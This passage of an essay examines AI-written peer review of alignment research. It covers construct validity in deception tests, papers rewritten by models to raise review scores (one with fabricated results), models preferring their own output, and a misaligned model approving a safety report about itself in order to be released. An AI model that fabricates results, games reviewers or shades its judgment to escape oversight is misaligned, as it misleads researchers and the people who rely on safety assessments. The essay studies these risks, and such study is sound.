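The premise about decisive flaws concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named after. Tests in every field can fail in this way, but the problem is especially hard to avoid in alignment research. For example, a false answer counts as deception only if the model had the correct information and was not making an honest mistake or playing a role it was told to play.

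Suppose a paper presents a training method meant to make models more honest. The researchers give a model a long product file that mentions a defect. A simulated customer asks whether the product has any defects, and the researchers count every "no" as deception. Training lowers the deception rate from 46% to 19%, and the researchers claim to have cut deception by more than half.

In a checklist-style review, the reviewer might write that the paper is timely and clearly written but tests only two models, uses one dataset, lacks an ablation and doesn't report error bars. The reviewer gives it a 6, with a stated confidence of 4. Each criticism is reasonable, and the authors could address all of them in two weeks.

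An expert asks whether the model had found the defect in the file. The authors check by asking it, in a neutral setting, to list every defect mentioned there:

| Out of 1,000 conversations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't find the defect and said there was none | 400 | 100 |
| It could find the defect but said there was none | 60 | 90 |
| It could find the defect and admitted it | 540 | 810 |

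Before training, the model could find the defect in 600 conversations and denied it in 60 of them. After training, it could find the defect in 900 and denied it in 90. The method taught the model to read long files but had no effect on its honesty, since it denied the defect in 10% of these conversations both before and after training. The number of deceptive answers rose because the model found more defects that it could deny.

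Testing more models and datasets and adding error bars would not have exposed this mistake, and would probably have reproduced the same false result more precisely. A company relying on the paper might think its model had become much less deceptive when it had only become more capable.

A strong model might well ask the same question and find the flaw in this example, especially if instructed to check whether the evidence supports the main claim. The example also doesn't show how common such flaws are in alignment papers, which would take a systematic review.

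In METR's reviews, which covered company reports rather than conference papers, the main objection was to the step from evidence to conclusion. Anthropic's report also lists a limitation of this kind, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, running the test on more examples won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

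### Whether weak claims get through

One AI-written review with an inflated rating rarely gets a weak paper accepted when the other reviewers oppose it. A bigger risk may be that it takes the place of a reviewer who would have found the flaw. If reviewers work independently and reviewer i notices the flaw with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

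Suppose each of four human reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one does is 76%. If an AI-written review with a 10% chance of identifying the flaw replaces one of them, the chance falls to 69%, and with two such reviews it falls to 60%. If both reviews come from models with the same blind spot, so that the second adds nothing to the first, the chance is 56%. But if one human is replaced by an AI-written review with a 50% chance of identifying the flaw, the chance rises to 83%.

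So it matters a lot how often AI-written reviews catch this kind of flaw compared with the reviews they replace. Biswas and colleagues' test with planted errors comes closest to measuring this. GPT-5 with a single prompt was much worse at finding errors in how the evidence supports the claims than at finding technical errors, but AAAI's full system narrowed that gap. The test didn't compare AI reviews with human ones, and the papers weren't specifically about alignment.

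Authors may also be able to satisfy an AI reviewer without doing any new research. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. They used four prompts and 60 papers, and had three models rate the results. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

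Baumann and colleagues inspected five rewritten papers whose ratings had gone up by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an ablation section with fabricated accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem that the original had not proved. The increase in ratings is therefore not always due to wording alone. In the invented deception paper, a rewriting model could have added the missing ablation without anyone running it.

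Fabricated results can fool human reviewers too, and submitting them is misconduct whoever reviews the paper. But AI makes them easier to produce, and it lets authors who expect an AI-written review see similar criticisms in advance.

### Whether unusual work suffers

There is less evidence that AI-written reviews misjudge unusual conceptual work, such as a paper that proposes a new definition of deception without experiments. Reviewers who ask for more datasets would have little useful to say about such a paper. AAAI's survey respondents complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, which fits this concern.

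Baumann and colleagues expect AI reviewing to disadvantage unconventional research because authors would learn to write in the style that AI reviewers score highly. The abstracts and introductions of the rewritten papers were more alike than those of the originals, with an average similarity of 0.529 compared with 0.497. This is evidence about style more than ideas, and the same two models rewrote all 60 papers, which would make them more alike regardless of how the papers were reviewed.

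The newest models' strictness could hurt conceptual papers more than leniency did. In Guo's test, several of them gave low ratings even to papers that had won awards. A mistaken rejection is harder to notice than a mistaken acceptance, because other researchers can find errors in a published paper but may never read a rejected one. The Alignment Forum limits this damage somewhat, because authors can post their papers there even if a conference rejects them.

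### Reasons to worry less

Much alignment research is ordinary empirical work. Researchers who propose a way to make models refuse dangerous requests need to compare it with existing methods, test it on several models and report how often it blocks harmless requests. A checklist covers much of that. Even the invented deception paper would have failed against the right baseline, a model trained to find facts in long files but not trained in honesty. Asking for a baseline is a standard request, and a reviewer who asked for this one and explained why would have exposed the mistake.

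Human reviewing of this area is also unreliable. The figure of 0.60 is for the average of a paper's reviewers. With about 3.8 reviews per paper, it implies that two reviewers' ratings correlate at only about 0.28 for societal papers, compared with 0.41 for generative models. Societal papers might simply be closer in quality, rather than reviewed less well. With agreement this low, an AI-written review doesn't have to be very good to match a typical human one.

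Baumann and colleagues reply that people's mistakes partly cancel out when an area chair combines their reviews, while different models tend to make the same mistakes, and a rewrite that fools one model may also fool others. This is a good argument against replacing most of a paper's reviewers with models, but a much weaker one against adding an AI review to a full set of human ones.

An added AI review could catch errors that experts miss, as it did for papers in *Nature* journals. For alignment papers, its value depends largely on whether people can check what it reports. Researchers could find out in an afternoon whether the model in the deception paper had located the defects, but a vague remark that the evaluation "may lack validity" gives them nothing to test. False alarms also take up experts' time, and Baumann and colleagues cite reports of error-detection tools with false positive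 rates as high as 35%.

Newer models may be better reviewers as well as stricter ones. Baumann and colleagues accept that future systems might overcome the problems they found, but say this doesn't justify using systems that still have them. But their tests used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show how well the models of December 2026 would review.

### Models that judge research on models

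Alignment research is harder to vet with AI than most research because the system that writes the review may be the one the paper is about, or a closely related one, and may have helped produce the research. Such help is becoming more common. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

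Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met those standards. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

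A model might do this because it favours text that resembles its own. It might also lack the skill to see a flaw in its work, and so miss it both as author and as reviewer. Either way, if a model designs a deception test without checking whether the tested model had the relevant information, a review by the same model is less likely to point this out than a review by someone who would have designed the test differently.

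Having another company's model review a machine-written paper is only a partial remedy. Mueller found that different companies' models make many of the same errors. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 favoured machine-written papers even though DeepSeek models had written them.

In Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did. This could reflect a bias towards a model's own family, or Claude may respond less to rewording, whoever does it. To tell which, researchers would also need papers that Claude had rewritten.

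These results concern who wrote the text. A model that reviews a paper about its own safety might be biased for a different reason, since a favourable review could help it get released or gain more freedom. Researchers could test for this by giving a model two copies of a safety paper, identical except for the name of the tested model, and comparing the ratings.

Anthropic already asks a model for this kind of review. Its August report includes a section of about two pages, titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Claude comments on the argument that Anthropic's models pose little risk. The review may be honest and useful if the argument is right, but a model's approval is worthless if the model has the kind of hidden misalignment that the report tries to rule out.

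Some invented numbers make this precise. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reviewing model is severely misaligned and hides it. An honest model would approve the report 80% of the time, and a misaligned one 95% of the time, because it benefits from the approval. By Bayes' rule, after an approval the chance of hidden misalignment is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.80) = 1.2%.

The approval has made misalignment slightly more likely. However, people can check a specific criticism without trusting the model. If Claude says that a monitoring test left out a type of attack, Anthropic's staff or METR can look at the test and see whether that is true.
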